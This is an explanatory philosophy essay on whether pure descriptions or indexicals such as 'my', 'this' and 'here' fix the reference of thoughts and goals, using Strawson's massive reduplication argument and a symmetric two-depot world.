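# Massive Reduplication: Can Pointing Fix What an Indexical Goal Is About?

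## What does it mean for a goal to point at something?

Reference is the relation between a representation, such as a name, a thought or a map, and the thing it stands for. Philosophers of language ask what makes this relation hold, for example what makes "Kyoto" stand for one particular city. Massive reduplication, the possibility that another region of the universe exactly repeats this one, is a hard case for any answer. The philosopher P. F. Strawson raised it in *Individuals* (1959). He argued that a description in general terms might always fit a second thing, and that reference therefore depends on words such as "this" and "here", which tie a thing to the speaker.

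The same difficulty arises for goals. A saver who wants more money usually wants it in her own account. Suppose that somewhere else an exact copy of her wants more money in an exact copy of that account. What determines that her wish is about her own account and not the copy? Stating the question precisely takes a few terms, most of which are based on everyday usage.

A particular is one individual thing, place, event or person: Napoleon, the city of Kyoto, the coin in somebody's left pocket. Particulars have properties and stand in relations, and any number of particulars can share these. A property is non-qualitative if it involves a specific particular, and qualitative if it doesn't. Having a mass of five grams is qualitative, while being five feet from Napoleon is non-qualitative because nothing could have that property without Napoleon. (Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia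 of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015).) Relations divide in the same way. *Defining Qualitative Properties* (Hoffmann-Kolss 2018) contrasts being acquainted with a famous philosopher, which is qualitative, with being acquainted with David Lewis, which is not.

According to a test that goes back to the philosopher Robert Adams, a property is qualitative if one can state it without a name or any other word that typically refers to a particular. As Hoffmann-Kolss notes, Adams suspected that the test was circular, because someone may already need the distinction between qualitative and non-qualitative properties to say which words typically refer to particulars. Many philosophers still use the test as a working definition, and it is good enough here. It classifies properties by what they involve, not by which things have them. For example, being red and having the colour that the Chinese flag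 actually has are properties of exactly the same things, but only the second involves a particular, the flag.

A pure description uses only qualitative properties. Openshaw's *Singular Thoughts and De Re Attitude Reports* compares two ways of thinking about a cat, only the second of which relies on a description. One person looks at Leonard the cat and thinks "He is tired". Another thinks about the first cat ever born at sea, whichever cat that was. Some cat presumably fits that description, but the thinker has no contact with it, and could have had the same thought if that cat had never existed and another had been born at sea first. The first person could not have had the same thought without Leonard. Philosophers say that this thought has singular content, meaning that it is about one particular thing and not about whatever fits a description.

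"He", as the first thinker uses it, is a demonstrative, a word such as "this" or "that" which picks out something present to the speaker. Philosophers often loosely call this pointing, even when no finger is involved. Most everyday descriptions mix describing with other ways of referring. "The tallest building in Kyoto" depends on a name, and "the car outside my house" depends on "my".

The next distinction is between a type and its tokens. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving a note for his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" and asks how many words are in it. The answer is two if we count word types and four if we count tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. Similarly, three Honda Civics are three tokens of one model. The distinction also applies to states of mind. Two patients can have the same type of pain, but each has his own token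 of it, so a doctor can relieve one patient's pain without relieving the other's.

Tokens matter because of indexicals, words whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, John and Mary both utter "I am hungry". They produce two tokens of one sentence, but John says that John is hungry and Mary says that Mary is. On David Kaplan's account, which many philosophers adopt, an indexical has a constant meaning, its character, and a content that varies with the occasion. The character works like a rule, which for "I" is that it refers to the speaker. Kaplan's list of indexicals also includes "here", "now" and "my". He separates "I" from demonstratives such as "that". "I" refers to the speaker whether or not she points at herself, while "that" needs something extra, perhaps a gesture or an intention, and philosophers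 have long disagreed about what.

An indexical goal is one its owner would state with an indexical such as "my" or "me", as in "keep my soup hot", "get me out of here" or "increase my resources". Two diners who each want their own soup kept hot have the same type of goal, but their goals are separate tokens, and a waiter who warms one bowl satisfies only one of them.

A name or description, however long, may not be able to replace an indexical. The best-known reason to think so is an anecdote in Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each circuit, until Perry realised that the sack was his. He had wanted the shopper with the torn sack to stop all along, but he did nothing about his own cart until he could think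 "I am making a mess". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) adds another of Perry's cases, in which a bear attacks John, one of two hikers. Both hikers believe that John is under attack, but John curls into a ball while his companion runs for help. They would still act differently if both also wanted John to live. These cases are mainly about belief, and philosophers dispute how much they prove, but they make it plausible that "I" and "my" help guide action in a way that other words do not.

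### Two depots and a reserve

A small imaginary world contains five things on a flat plain. In the west, an agent, A, draws on a depot, D, which holds 10 units of something useful, say grain. In the east, A′, an exact duplicate of A with the same build, memories and wants, draws on a depot, D′, which also holds 10 units. At the centre is a reserve, C, of 6 units. Whatever A does, A′ does at the same moment on the other side.

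Now turn the whole plain through half a circle about its centre. A lands where A′ was and A′ where A was. The depots change places in the same way. C turns on the spot. When the turn is over the world looks exactly as it did before, and it would do so to any instrument. (A mirror would be less exact. If A is right-handed then A's mirror image is left-handed, but a half turn brings a right-handed agent round to a right-handed agent.)

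Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a symmetry, or an automorphism. The definition in Caulton and Butterfield (2011), in *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics*, goes like this. Start with a permutation π of the things in a world, that is, a reshuffling in which each thing goes to one place on the list and no two go to the same place. Then π is a symmetry if, for every property *F* and every relation *R*:

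- *x* has *F* if and only if π(*x*) has *F*;
- *x* bears *R* to *y* if and only if π(*x*) bears *R* to π(*y*).

Relations among three or more things must be preserved in the same way. We can check the half turn by hand. It swaps D and D′, the only two things that hold 10 units, and leaves the only thing that holds 6 in place. The relation "draws on" holds in only two cases, A to D and A′ to D′. The turn swaps these cases, so the list stays the same.

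Not every exchange of duplicates satisfies the definition. If the two agents were swapped but the depots were not, the definition would require A′ to draw on D, which A′ does not do. The half turn works because it moves each agent together with the depot that agent uses, but it would fail if D held an eleventh unit.

Caulton and Butterfield remark that a philosopher who counts *being D* as a genuine property will accept only one symmetry, the permutation that leaves everything where it is, unless he exempts such properties from the test. So in the definition, "every property" has to mean every qualitative property, and "every relation" every qualitative relation, including causal ones. The labels "D", "D′", "west" and "east" come from someone describing the world from outside, since nothing on the plain marks one side as the western one.

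If the two sides are alike in every qualitative respect, one might wonder whether there are really two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* recounts how Max Black made this puzzle famous in 1952 with a universe that contains only two exactly similar iron spheres, some distance apart. Most people find that they can imagine it. Caulton and Butterfield call the spheres weakly discernible, because each bears a relation to the other that neither bears to itself. The same is true of the depots, since D is some distance from D′ and neither is any distance from itself. That is enough to show that there are two depots, but not to determine which is which.

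A wants "more of my resources", and at the same moment A′ has a token of the same goal, in the same words. Nearly everyone's first reaction is that A's goal concerns the stock in D and the goal of A′ concerns the stock in D′. The question is what, if anything, makes this so. D might fit a description that D′ does not. The answer might instead be the history of grain passing from D to A, some difference that A can detect, or simply the fact that A is the one doing the wanting. How A could find out which depot the goal concerns is a separate question, since there may be a fact of the matter that A is in no position to know.

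Suppose a speaker knows two men called Boris, a private friend and a former prime minister of the United Kingdom, and says "Boris likes to party". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) uses this case to show that the truth of the remark depends on facts about one man and not the other, so a puzzled listener does well to ask which Boris is meant. A goal needs a definite object for a similar reason. It ranks outcomes as better or worse, and it can do that only if there is something for them to be better or worse for. Suppose two units of grain arrive at D and none at D′. This is an improvement if A's goal concerns D, but not if it concerns D′. If the goal doesn't definitely concern either one, it doesn't determine whether the delivery is an improvement. It would still rank an outcome in which both depots gained as better, but agents constantly face choices in which one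 store grows and another does not, and an indefinite goal can't guide those choices.

### Three situations that look alike

Philosophers discuss duplicates under at least three different suppositions, and the two-depot world, with small changes, can illustrate each.

Without A′ and D′, only A, D and C are left. The description "the depot with 10 units" then fits only D, but A cannot be sure of this, because it has never explored the east and cannot rule out that a duplicate agent and depot are there.

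If we put A′ and D′ back and add a lighthouse on the far eastern edge of the plain, "the depot with 10 units" fits both D and D′. But the lighthouse makes the world as a whole asymmetric, so "the depot with 10 units that is farther from a lighthouse" is a pure description that fits only D, even if A has never heard of the lighthouse. In the standard terms, as used in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on haecceitism, qualitative duplicates share all their intrinsic qualitative properties, the ones a thing has regardless of its surroundings, while qualitatively indiscernible things share all their qualitative properties. With the lighthouse in place, D and D′ are therefore duplicates but discernible.

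Without the lighthouse, the world is exactly symmetric again. D and D′ are now indiscernible, so any pure description that fits one, however long, also fits the other. (C is unaffected, since "the store with 6 units" still fits only C.) When a duplicate was merely possible, A could have surveyed the plain to find out whether there was one. When the lighthouse stood, a good enough survey would have given A a description that fit D but not D′. In the symmetric world, A could learn every qualitative fact and still have no such description.

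Exact symmetry also raises a separate question about whole worlds. In one imagined history, everything is exactly as it actually is, except that you never exist and someone called Double, who has all your qualitative properties, lives your life. One can ask whether this is a real alternative or the same history under another name. Haecceitism is the view that the world could differ in who is who without differing in any qualitative respect. One can likewise ask whether a plain with D in the east and D′ in the west would be a different plain. The question about A's goal arises whatever one thinks about these alternatives, because D and D′ exist side by side in one world, whereas Double takes your place in another.

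Accounts of Strawson's case differ in what they suppose. Openshaw considers what would follow if the actual world turned out to consist of duplicate regions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* locates the threat in the mere possibility of reduplication. This is a much weaker supposition, since it requires only that the speaker cannot rule out a second depot or a symmetric universe, not that either exists.

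## Why can a description in general terms not guarantee a single referent?

Whether Strawson needed a real duplicate or only a possible one depends on what he was trying to explain. *Individuals* begins with conversation, in which a hearer identifies the particular a speaker mentions when he knows which one it is. Nachigami (2023), in *Causation and Identification*, points out that Strawson also says a speaker identifies a thing when he singles it out in his own thought, even if no listener can tell which thing he has in mind. A description might therefore fail a hearer, who needs to find the thing, or a speaker, who needs to have one thing in mind.

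Suppose a stranger on a train says that a vet and a farmer were arguing in a pub and the vet threw her drink. You know which of the two threw it, but not which woman in the world she is, and the stranger may have made her up. Strawson calls this story-relative identification. *Transcendental response* (2022), a handout for a metaphysics course, gives a similar case. Someone who knows only that Mahler was an Austrian composer can distinguish him from Brahms, whom she knows to be German, but not from other Austrian composers.

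Strawson wanted to know how people identify things without a frame of this kind. When a dog is in view, "this dog" is enough, because speaker and hearer share the scene. But most of what people talk about is out of sight. Strawson held that a name is worthless without a description that identifies its bearer. Many things also share a name, and most pebbles have none. That leaves descriptions, but "the husband of Alma Mahler" identifies someone only if we can already identify Alma Mahler. In his chapter on *Individuals*, Clifford Brown asks whether general terms alone can ever secure reference to a particular, or whether reference always depends on the speaker's own surroundings.

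Strawson calls a description in general terms alone a pure individuating description, and his example is "the first dog to be born at sea". Even without massive reduplication, this description could fail to pick out a single dog, either because no dog fits or because two puppies were born at the same moment on different ships. Adding details, such as a storm and a one-eyed mother, makes a tie less likely but, as Nachigami notes, also makes it more likely that no dog fits. And if exactly one dog does fit, the speaker and hearer still can't say how it is related to anything else they know of.

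Even if the speaker knew everything about his own part of the universe, including that only one dog there fits his description, there might still be "another particular, answering to the same description, in another sector of the universe" (Strawson, quoted in Openshaw's *Singular Representation*, 2018). The speaker can add a description of his sector, with its oceans, ships and stars, but the other sector might have ones just like them. According to the massive reduplication argument, another sector could match any general terms he adds.

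A description in purely general terms cannot mention any particular person, place or event. The handout's example is someone in Tibet or on Jupiter who fits the same descriptions as Mahler, such as "husband of Alma Mahler" and "Austrian composer who died in 1911". Strictly, nobody on Jupiter could fit these, because they mention Alma Mahler and Austria, and the date counts years from a particular event. The example works only if general terms replace all of these, so that "Austrian" becomes something like "from a mountainous country with a fondness for opera". Names hidden in everyday descriptions probably explain much of the feeling that a description guarantees a single referent.

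Strawson accepted that in real conversation nobody worries about distant sectors. If a neighbour mentions "the plumber who came on Tuesday", you know from context that there is such a plumber, and you don't ask whether another one on the far side of the galaxy fits the description. But Strawson thought this practical answer only records that people are satisfied with an imperfect description, without explaining why they are entitled to be. If the neighbour contributed only general terms, it would remain open which of countless possible plumbers he meant, yet everyone rightly treats the matter as settled. Strawson concluded that something besides general terms must settle it, and proposed a demonstrative element that ties the plumber to the speaker's surroundings.

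### What the speaker can know and what the words refer to

Strawson objects that the speaker lacks a guarantee, which could be a guarantee of either of two things. The first is knowledge of which thing is in question. Openshaw traces Strawson's worry to the principle that to think of a particular, a thinker must be able to distinguish it from every other thing that, for all he knows, exists. Given that principle, a duplicate the thinker can't rule out is as much of a problem as a real one. In the version of the plain where the east is empty, "the depot with 10 units" doesn't distinguish D from a second such depot that, for all A knows, stands there.

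On the simplest view, a description refers to whatever alone fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* gives the example "The inventor of bifocals was bald", which is about a particular man only because he happens to fit the description. On this view, a merely possible duplicate does not prevent reference. If the east is empty, "the depot with 10 units" refers to D, however little A knows about the east. The description fails to refer only if D′ is really there.

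A merely possible duplicate can also count against the view that descriptions give our thoughts their objects. In a passage that Openshaw quotes, the philosopher Gareth Evans imagines an exact duplicate of the solar system somewhere in the universe. He holds that our thoughts would then have the same objects as they would without it. If he is right, descriptions would not give our thoughts their objects in the duplicated universe, since every description would fit two things. It would be strange if some other mechanism took over whenever a distant copy came into existence, so descriptions presumably don't give our thoughts their objects in our universe either.

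That last step is not conclusive, because descriptions could fix reference wherever they can, with something else fixing it where they can't. But anyone who holds this view has to explain what the something else is, and it is then hard to see why they would still need the descriptions. Philosophers can therefore use the argument as a reason to believe in singular propositions, which have the thing itself as a constituent, although Strawson's own conclusion was about how people identify things.

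### Why no amount of detail separates D from D′

On the exactly symmetric plain, with A′ and D′ back in the east and no lighthouse, we can prove that any pure description that fits D also fits D′. Whether a thing fits a pure description depends only on qualitative facts, and the half turn that swaps D and D′ changes none of them.

Let *s* be a symmetry and *a* any thing in the world. Even a very elaborate description can't distinguish *a* from *s*(*a*), because every description is built step by step from simple ones, and no step introduces a difference between the two.

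- The simplest descriptions ascribe a qualitative property or relation, such as "*x* holds 10 units" or "*x* draws on *y*". These hold of *a* exactly when they hold of *s*(*a*), by the definition of a symmetry. "*x* is the same thing as *y*" is also safe, because *s* never sends two things to one place.
- If two descriptions each treat *a* and *s*(*a*) alike, so do their combinations with "not", "and" and "or".
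- Suppose *a* fits a description because some thing *b* is suitably related to it. Then *s*(*b*) is related in the same way to *s*(*a*). The converse holds too, because everything in the world is *s* of something. "Every" adds nothing, since "every depot is full" means that no depot is not full.

So for every pure description *F*:

*F*(*a*) if and only if *F*(*s*(*a*)).

The description "a depot that some agent draws on, and that has a reserve of 6 units halfway between it and another depot" fits both D and D′. D fits with A as the agent and D′ as the other depot. The half turn takes A to A′ and swaps the depots, so D′ fits with A′ as the agent and D as the other depot. Adding a direction doesn't help. "The depot half a turn clockwise from the other depot" also fits both, because half a turn clockwise from either one leads to the other.

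Adding a word such as "only" to a description doesn't guarantee a single referent. Let *U*(*x*) mean that *x* fits *F* and nothing else does. In symbols, *U*(*x*) is *F*(*x*) together with "for every *y*, if *F*(*y*) then *y* = *x*". This contains no names, so it is also a pure description, and the result applies to it. If *U*(*a*) holds, so does *U*(*s*(*a*)). But if *U*(*a*) holds, nothing except *a* fits *F*, so *s*(*a*) must be *a*. A thing that some symmetry moves therefore has no pure description to itself. The half turn moves D, so D can't have one, but it leaves C in place, so C can. For example, "the only depot with 10 units" fits neither depot.

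"First" fails in a similar way. Since the plain is symmetric, workers must have filled both depots at the same moment. "The first depot filled" therefore fits both depots if it means one that no other preceded, and neither if it means one that preceded every other. Even if the phrase did fit only one depot, that could be the wrong one. If the eastern depot were a year older, the plain would be asymmetric and "the first depot filled" would fit only D′, even when A used the phrase with the grain in front of it in mind. The same could happen with Strawson's dog if a puppy had been born a year earlier on an ocean in some other galaxy.

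### Long odds and long descriptions

One reply is that duplicates are very improbable, and it has force against the worry about knowledge. A speaker can know that only one dog fits his description, just as people know where they left their bicycles even though a thief might have moved one in the last minute. He lacks certainty about this, as he does about nearly everything. As for exact symmetry, Adams (1979) agrees that we have no reason to think any two actual things share all their qualitative properties, in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, which defends the view that being a particular thing is more than having certain qualities.

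The odds depend on the case, though. A thin description such as "a bearded man who repairs clocks" fits many people without any cosmic coincidence. And if the universe is infinite and matter is arranged randomly enough, any finite arrangement that had some chance of arising will almost certainly arise again elsewhere. Even excellent odds don't affect Evans's point. They give us reason to believe that only one thing fits a description, but they don't explain why the neighbour would still be talking about the plumber who came on Tuesday if a second plumber in a distant galaxy also fit it.

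Another reply is that a rich enough description will be unique, and often it will be. With the lighthouse back on the eastern edge, the world contains six things and no symmetry moves any of them. We can write down every qualitative fact about the six, using a variable for each, add that there is nothing else, and finish with "and *x* is the second thing on the list", where the second thing is D. If something other than D also fitted this description, there would be another way of matching the list to the six things that got every fact right, and moving each thing to its new match would be a symmetry that moved D. There is no such symmetry, so only D fits. The same method works for any world with finitely many things, and for infinite worlds if we allow infinitely long descriptions, so a thing has a pure description that fits only it exactly when no symmetry moves it.

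But the recipe's description covers the whole world, and nobody has such a description. Leibniz saw this, though he firmly believed that each individual has a complete qualitative concept. As Adams explains, Leibniz thought such a concept was infinitely complex, so that only God could grasp it distinctly. The rest of us have to speak of "the individual notion of Alexander", which identifies the concept through the man instead of the other way round.

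A partial description that happens to fit only one thing may fit the wrong one. Suppose A has heard a false rumour that the lighthouse is closer to A's own depot than to any other. "The 10-unit depot nearest the lighthouse" fits exactly one depot, D′, where A has never been.

### Leibniz's principle

Leibniz also held the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that no two things share all their qualities. If he was right, the symmetric plain is impossible and the proof about D and D′ describes nothing that could exist. Adams distinguishes three versions of the principle. The weakest is trivial because it counts being identical with D as a property, and only D has that property. The strongest says that no two things share all their non-relational qualities, which would rule out two perfectly matching ball bearings in the same box. The version that matters here is the intermediate one, which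 says that any two things differ in some qualitative property, relations included. Adams calls a qualitative property a suchness, and the property of being one particular thing, such as being D, a thisness.

Even if this middle principle is true, it gives less protection than it seems to. The plain with the lighthouse satisfies it, yet "the depot with 10 units" still fits both depots there. The principle ensures that each thing has a description that fits nothing else, but not that A or anyone else has that description, so Strawson's worry about knowledge remains.

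The principle would also have to be a necessary truth. If it merely happened to hold, duplicates like D and D′ would still be possible, and Evans could still ask what our thoughts would be about if they existed. Adams argues that it is not necessary. He begins with universes like Max Black's, which could contain far more than two iron spheres, including people who use language. They could be symmetrical about a point, a line or a plane throughout their history, or repeat to infinity in every direction "like a monstrous three-dimensional wallpaper pattern". As with D and D′, the distance between the matching things makes them two.

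A follower of Leibniz might answer that we have misdescribed the case. Perhaps there is only one depot, in a curved space where anyone who sets off from it in a straight line eventually comes back to it. Adams has another argument that this answer doesn't so easily meet. Everyone agrees that a plain could have 11 units in its western depot and 10 in its eastern one, since the depots then differ. If the identity of indiscernibles is a necessary truth, there can no longer be two depots once the extra unit is removed and everything else stays the same. But it is hard to see how removing one unit of grain in the west could affect whether there can be a depot in the east.

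Adams also gives a version about minds. Suppose he has a twin elsewhere in the universe whose life matches his own, except that one night when they are both 27 a dragon with ten horns chases Adams in a nightmare, while the twin's dragon has seven. The difference shows that they are two people. But Adams could surely have dreamed of seven horns. The two lives would then have matched completely, and he would not have become his twin. It may help to look at them when they are 22. They are already two people, though nothing has yet happened to tell them apart, and what makes them two at that age can't be a dream five years in the future. (This needs a world in which the past doesn't fix the future, as Adams acknowledges, since the twins' matching lives later diverge.)

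All these arguments rest on intuitions about what could have happened, as Adams acknowledges about the almost-matching globes he uses to introduce this style of argument. Someone devoted to Leibniz's principle can reject these intuitions, but must then accept that a trivial change, one horn more or one unit less, can make it impossible for a second person or depot to exist. That is much harder to believe than that exact duplicates are possible.

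If duplicates are possible, being D is not the same as having any suchness, however complicated, because D′ has every suchness that D has. Adams illustrates why this matters by imagining two exactly similar globes, Castor and Pollux, with a person living on each. Castor might cease to exist while Pollux goes on for ever, or the reverse. These two futures don't differ qualitatively, yet for the person on Castor, in one she dies and in the other somebody else does. She can want one and dread the other, but no purely qualitative description can specify which one she wants. Philosophers who reject haecceitism, and so deny that the two futures are distinct, have to account for her preference in some other way.

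Grasping D's thisness does not explain how we refer to D, because one must already be able to refer to D to say "the thing identical with D". Adams also warns against drawing conclusions about thisness from facts about reference. People often refer to a thing without knowing any quality that only it has, but that doesn't show that it has no such quality, and Leibniz could have accepted this fact about reference without changing his mind. Adams also notes that a demonstrative can convey something that a thisness does not. You might know a great deal about Gerald Ford, the former American president, and still not realise that the man disappearing over a hill in a golf cart is Ford.

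## How does a demonstrative pick out one thing?

Strawson's reply begins with things that speaker and hearer can see. De Lima (2006), in *Identifying Knowledge and Communication*, takes an example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Jem Finch notices a mad dog coming up the street and tells his sister Scout that he is looking at "that old dog down yonder", and she looks and recognises it. When he says the same words to Calpurnia, the family's cook, she can't see any dog. Jem refers to the same animal both times, but only Scout identifies it. She doesn't need a description that fits only one dog in the universe, because she only has to find the right dog in one street. As *Transcendental response* explains, pointing makes it clear which scene to search, and a similar dog in another galaxy isn't part of that scene.

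Strawson thought that a description can also identify something out of sight if it relates the thing to the speakers, or to something they can point at, in a way that nothing else is related. Suppose someone who knows nothing about music is listening to Mahler's Sixth Symphony in a concert hall. She can identify Mahler as the man who wrote the music now playing, and Alma Mahler as the woman he married. The sound she hears here and now comes from players reading printed parts, publishers printed those parts from a manuscript, a composer wrote the manuscript, and he married Alma. Each step leads to one person or thing, so the chain ends at Alma and nobody else.

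The chain has to start from this performance and not from the tune. If "the music now playing" meant a pattern of notes, then in a universe with a duplicate sector two men would have written that pattern, and the description would fit both. Only one of them wrote the manuscript behind the sounds in this hall. (The links here are causal, and some philosophers later proposed that such a history can fix reference even when the speaker couldn't describe it.)

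Pointing seldom works without some help from description. *Transcendental response* imagines an orchestra that garbles Mahler's Sixth Symphony so badly that it produces a piece someone else wrote. A listener who says "Mahler wrote the Sixth Symphony, which is that music now playing" is presumably still talking about the symphony, because she thinks that is what she hears. Pointing can be ambiguous even when the object is in plain view. In an example from *Rethinking Kaplan's 'Afterthoughts' about 'That'* (Lalor 1997), Ernie points at a vase and says "That is beautiful", and he might mean its shape or its colour.

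### One system of space and time

Strawson expects everything we might mention to have a unique relation to here and now because the particulars we talk about all belong to one system of space and time, in which we have a place too. If Alma Mahler existed at all, she lived a certain number of years ago, at a certain distance and in a certain direction from where the listener is sitting. Strawson doesn't prove this, but he holds that we have to accept it to make sense of how we think about particulars at all. Nachigami adds that Strawson takes it to be a very basic fact about the framework we have, and doesn't claim that any possible thinker would need that framework. If there were things with no spatial or temporal relation to us, his account would give us no way to identify them by relating them to here and now, but it is hard to think of a case where anyone has needed to.

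Strawson (1992) argues in *Analysis and Metaphysics* that to have a general concept, such as that of a sheep, we must be able to tell one case of it from another. We can do this when we see two sheep in different parts of a field, or hear a clock strike twelve times. He considers the Leibnizian objection that we could instead tell things apart by their qualities, since any two leaves in a forest will differ if we look hard enough. He replies that two leaves can't differ in shape or colour unless they already differ in where or when they are.

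On the symmetric plain, D and D′ are in different places, but every distance from D to something else has a matching distance from D′. Picking out one of them requires a starting point, which "here" supplies. A's own depot is the near one, and the other is on the far side of the reserve.

In a finite world, a thing has a pure description that fits only it when no symmetry moves it. If the description can also mention the starting point A, the same proof requires only that no symmetry leaving *A* in place moves the thing. The plain's only symmetries are the half turn, which moves A, and the one that leaves everything in place. So A can identify everything on the plain, including A′ and D′, by its relations to A.

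Some speakers cannot single out a depot by its relation to themselves. Suppose an observer is on top of the reserve, and its body, like a round post with an eye on each side, is the same after half a turn. The half turn now leaves the observer in place and swaps the depots, so no relation to the observer distinguishes D from D′. If the observer grows an arm and stretches it towards D, the arm distinguishes the depots, and the world is no longer symmetrical. Strawson's reply therefore works only for speakers whose position or posture distinguishes the things around them. Human beings nearly always meet this condition because they have a front and a back.

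### From a speaker to a referent

Many people say "here", so something must determine which place each use of the word refers to. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1947 that words of this kind refer by way of their own tokens, and called them token-reflexive. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) quotes Reichenbach's definitions. He defines "I" as "the person who utters this token", "now" by the time when the speaker produces the token, and "this table" by the gesture that goes with the token.

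The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* uses the example of Bertrand Russell saying "I am a philosopher", where *t*₁ is his token of "I". On Reichenbach's analysis, "I" means "the person who utters this token", so the remark means that the person who utters *t*₁ is a philosopher. If "this token" required pointing, it could pick out the wrong token, because Russell might point at a sentence that someone else had written on a blackboard. Reichenbach avoids this problem by having each token refer to itself. Self-reference is useful here because a token needs no distinguishing description to be itself, and it is never identical with its duplicate, however similar the two are.

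As a theory of meaning, Reichenbach's account has odd consequences. If Russell repeats a sentence containing "I", he produces a new token and so says something different. And if "I" meant "the person who utters this token", then the sentence "If no one were to utter this token, I would not exist" would be true. In Kaplan's view, Reichenbach confused a rule for finding what a word refers to with a synonym for the word. The token helps us find the speaker, but what he says is about himself, not the token.

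Kaplan's own theory, with its distinction between character and content, has two steps:

- A word's character takes us from a context to a content. A context is an occasion of use, with a speaker, a time, a place and a possible state of the world.
- Its content takes us from a set of circumstances, actual or merely possible, to whatever the word applies to in them.

Given a speaker, the content of "I" is that very person in all circumstances, which is why Kaplan calls such words directly referential.

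"My" works in the same way, and we can take "my depot" to mean the depot that the speaker draws on. When A and A′ each say it, the rule gives these results:

| Speaker | "My" refers to | Content of "my depot" | Depot that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | the depot that A draws on | D |
| A′ | A′ | the depot that A′ draws on | D′ |

The content here is not quite D itself, because if A had drawn on D′ all along, D′ would have been the depot A draws on. To get D itself into the content, Kaplan invented the word "dthat", which turns a description into a directly referential expression. In A's mouth, "dthat [the depot I draw on]" refers to D even when we consider circumstances in which A uses some other depot. Kaplan saw that this way of talking commits him to haecceitism, since it assumes that we can ask how D itself would have fared in other circumstances. He accepted the view but disliked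 one apparent consequence, that the world might have been qualitatively the same with its individuals rearranged.

We can now see how a rule that treats both sides of the plain alike can still give A and A′ different depots. Let *r*(*c*) be the depot that "my depot" picks out in context *c*, and let *s* be the half turn. Because the rule mentions no particulars, turning the plain and then applying the rule gives the same depot as applying the rule and then turning the plain:

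*r*(*s*(*c*)) = *s*(*r*(*c*)).

If *c* is A's context, then *r*(*c*) is D, and both sides of the equation equal D′. A pure description obeys the same equation, but it has what Kaplan calls a fixed character, so it picks out the same thing whichever agent is speaking. It can therefore pick out only something that the half turn leaves in place, such as the reserve.

According to Kaplan, a word such as "that" also needs a demonstration, usually a pointing gesture, to pick something out. He tentatively analyses a demonstration as presenting "the individual that has appearance A from here now", and notes that the same demonstration in a different location may present a twin. The agents A and A′ point at depots that look exactly alike, but they pick out different depots because they point from different places.

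A demonstration can fail if the speaker is hallucinating, or if she says "that vine" while pointing at two vines twisted together. But the causes of failure are in front of the speaker or in her head, where she and her listeners have some chance of noticing them, so a third vine in a distant galaxy makes no difference. "I" hardly ever fails, because anyone who uses it is there to be referred to. "Here" and "now" are nearly as reliable. Lalor extends one of Kaplan's examples to someone who wakes up in the boot of a moving car and says "It is awful to be here now". She refers to the right place and time although she could not describe either well enough to single it out.

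### When the duplicate says "this" too

One might think that demonstratives only move the problem. A says "this depot" while pointing at D, and at the same moment A′ says the same words while pointing at D′. If a description fails because it fits both depots, why would a word that both speakers use do better?

Lalor describes identical twins, Bert and Ernie, who have grown up in exactly similar conditions and are hunting for each other in a symmetrical game of hide-and-seek. They meet, and each exclaims "I finally found you!" The words have the same character both times, but Ernie has said that Ernie found Bert, and Bert has said that Bert found Ernie. Neither twin had to know a fact that distinguished him from his brother to say this.

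The objection is right that the word "this" alone doesn't determine a depot, but that would be a problem only if a word had to refer to something apart from anyone's use of it. In *Analysis and Metaphysics*, Strawson says that "here" and "now" indicate a point in an objective world, but only relative to particular subjects at particular times. It makes no sense to ask which region the words refer to apart from every occasion on which they occur "in the mouths or minds of experiencing subjects". Because Strawson includes minds, his point covers thoughts as well as speech, so it can apply to unspoken goals.

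A second speaker therefore affects the two kinds of expression differently. If A and A′ both say "the depot with 10 units", each utterance still fits both depots. If they both say "my depot", each utterance picks out only the speaker's own depot, because the same rule applies to both speakers.

A doesn't have to pick out its own utterance from a list before making it. The two utterances are as alike as the depots, so nobody could say in purely general terms which one is A's. This is a problem only for someone who wants to describe the plain from outside and talk about one side in particular, and that person also needs a label or a position to refer from.

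How we count uses does matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a note reading "I will return at 2:30" that its author sticks on an office door and uses again a week later. The note is a single token with two uses, each about a different afternoon. Kaplan considers the answering-machine message "I am not here now", in which "now" refers to the time when a caller hears it, not the time of recording. In such cases we need to know which occasion counts before we can apply the rule, but the rule does not depend in either case on whether there is a duplicate elsewhere.

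The reply also relies on a rule for which relation counts, since A bears many relations to D′ as well as to D. For example, D′ is the only depot that A's duplicate draws on. "My depot" means the depot the speaker draws on, not the one the speaker's duplicate draws on, because English speakers use "my" that way. Convention can't settle this for a wordless thought or want, so anyone who extends the reply to them needs another explanation of why one relation counts and not another.

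### Russell's complaint

Strawson had connected reference with occasions of use before *Individuals*, in "On Referring" (1950). There he attacked Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, according to which "The *F* is *G*" means that there is one and only one *F* and that it is *G*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Strawson replied that a sentence such as "The king of France is bald" has a meaning because there are rules for what a use of it amounts to in different circumstances. It can have that meaning even when there is no king to refer to.

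Russell, in *Mr Strawson on Referring* (1957), complained that Strawson had treated two problems as one. The first is how to interpret phrases of the form "the so-and-so", and the second concerns what Russell called egocentric words, which are roughly the indexicals. Strawson had emphasized the word "present" in "the present King of France", and Russell answered that if he had written "in 1905" instead, Strawson's argument would have collapsed. He also offered two sentences with no egocentric words, "the square-root of minus one is half the square-root of minus four" and "the cube of three is the integer immediately preceding the second perfect number".

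Russell was right that these are two problems. The sentence about the cube of three is a good example. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The first is 6 (1 + 2 + 3) and the second is 28, so the description fits only 27, whoever is speaking. This doesn't undermine the argument in *Individuals*, which is about particulars in space and time. The whole numbers in their order have no symmetry, so a pure description can single out any of them.

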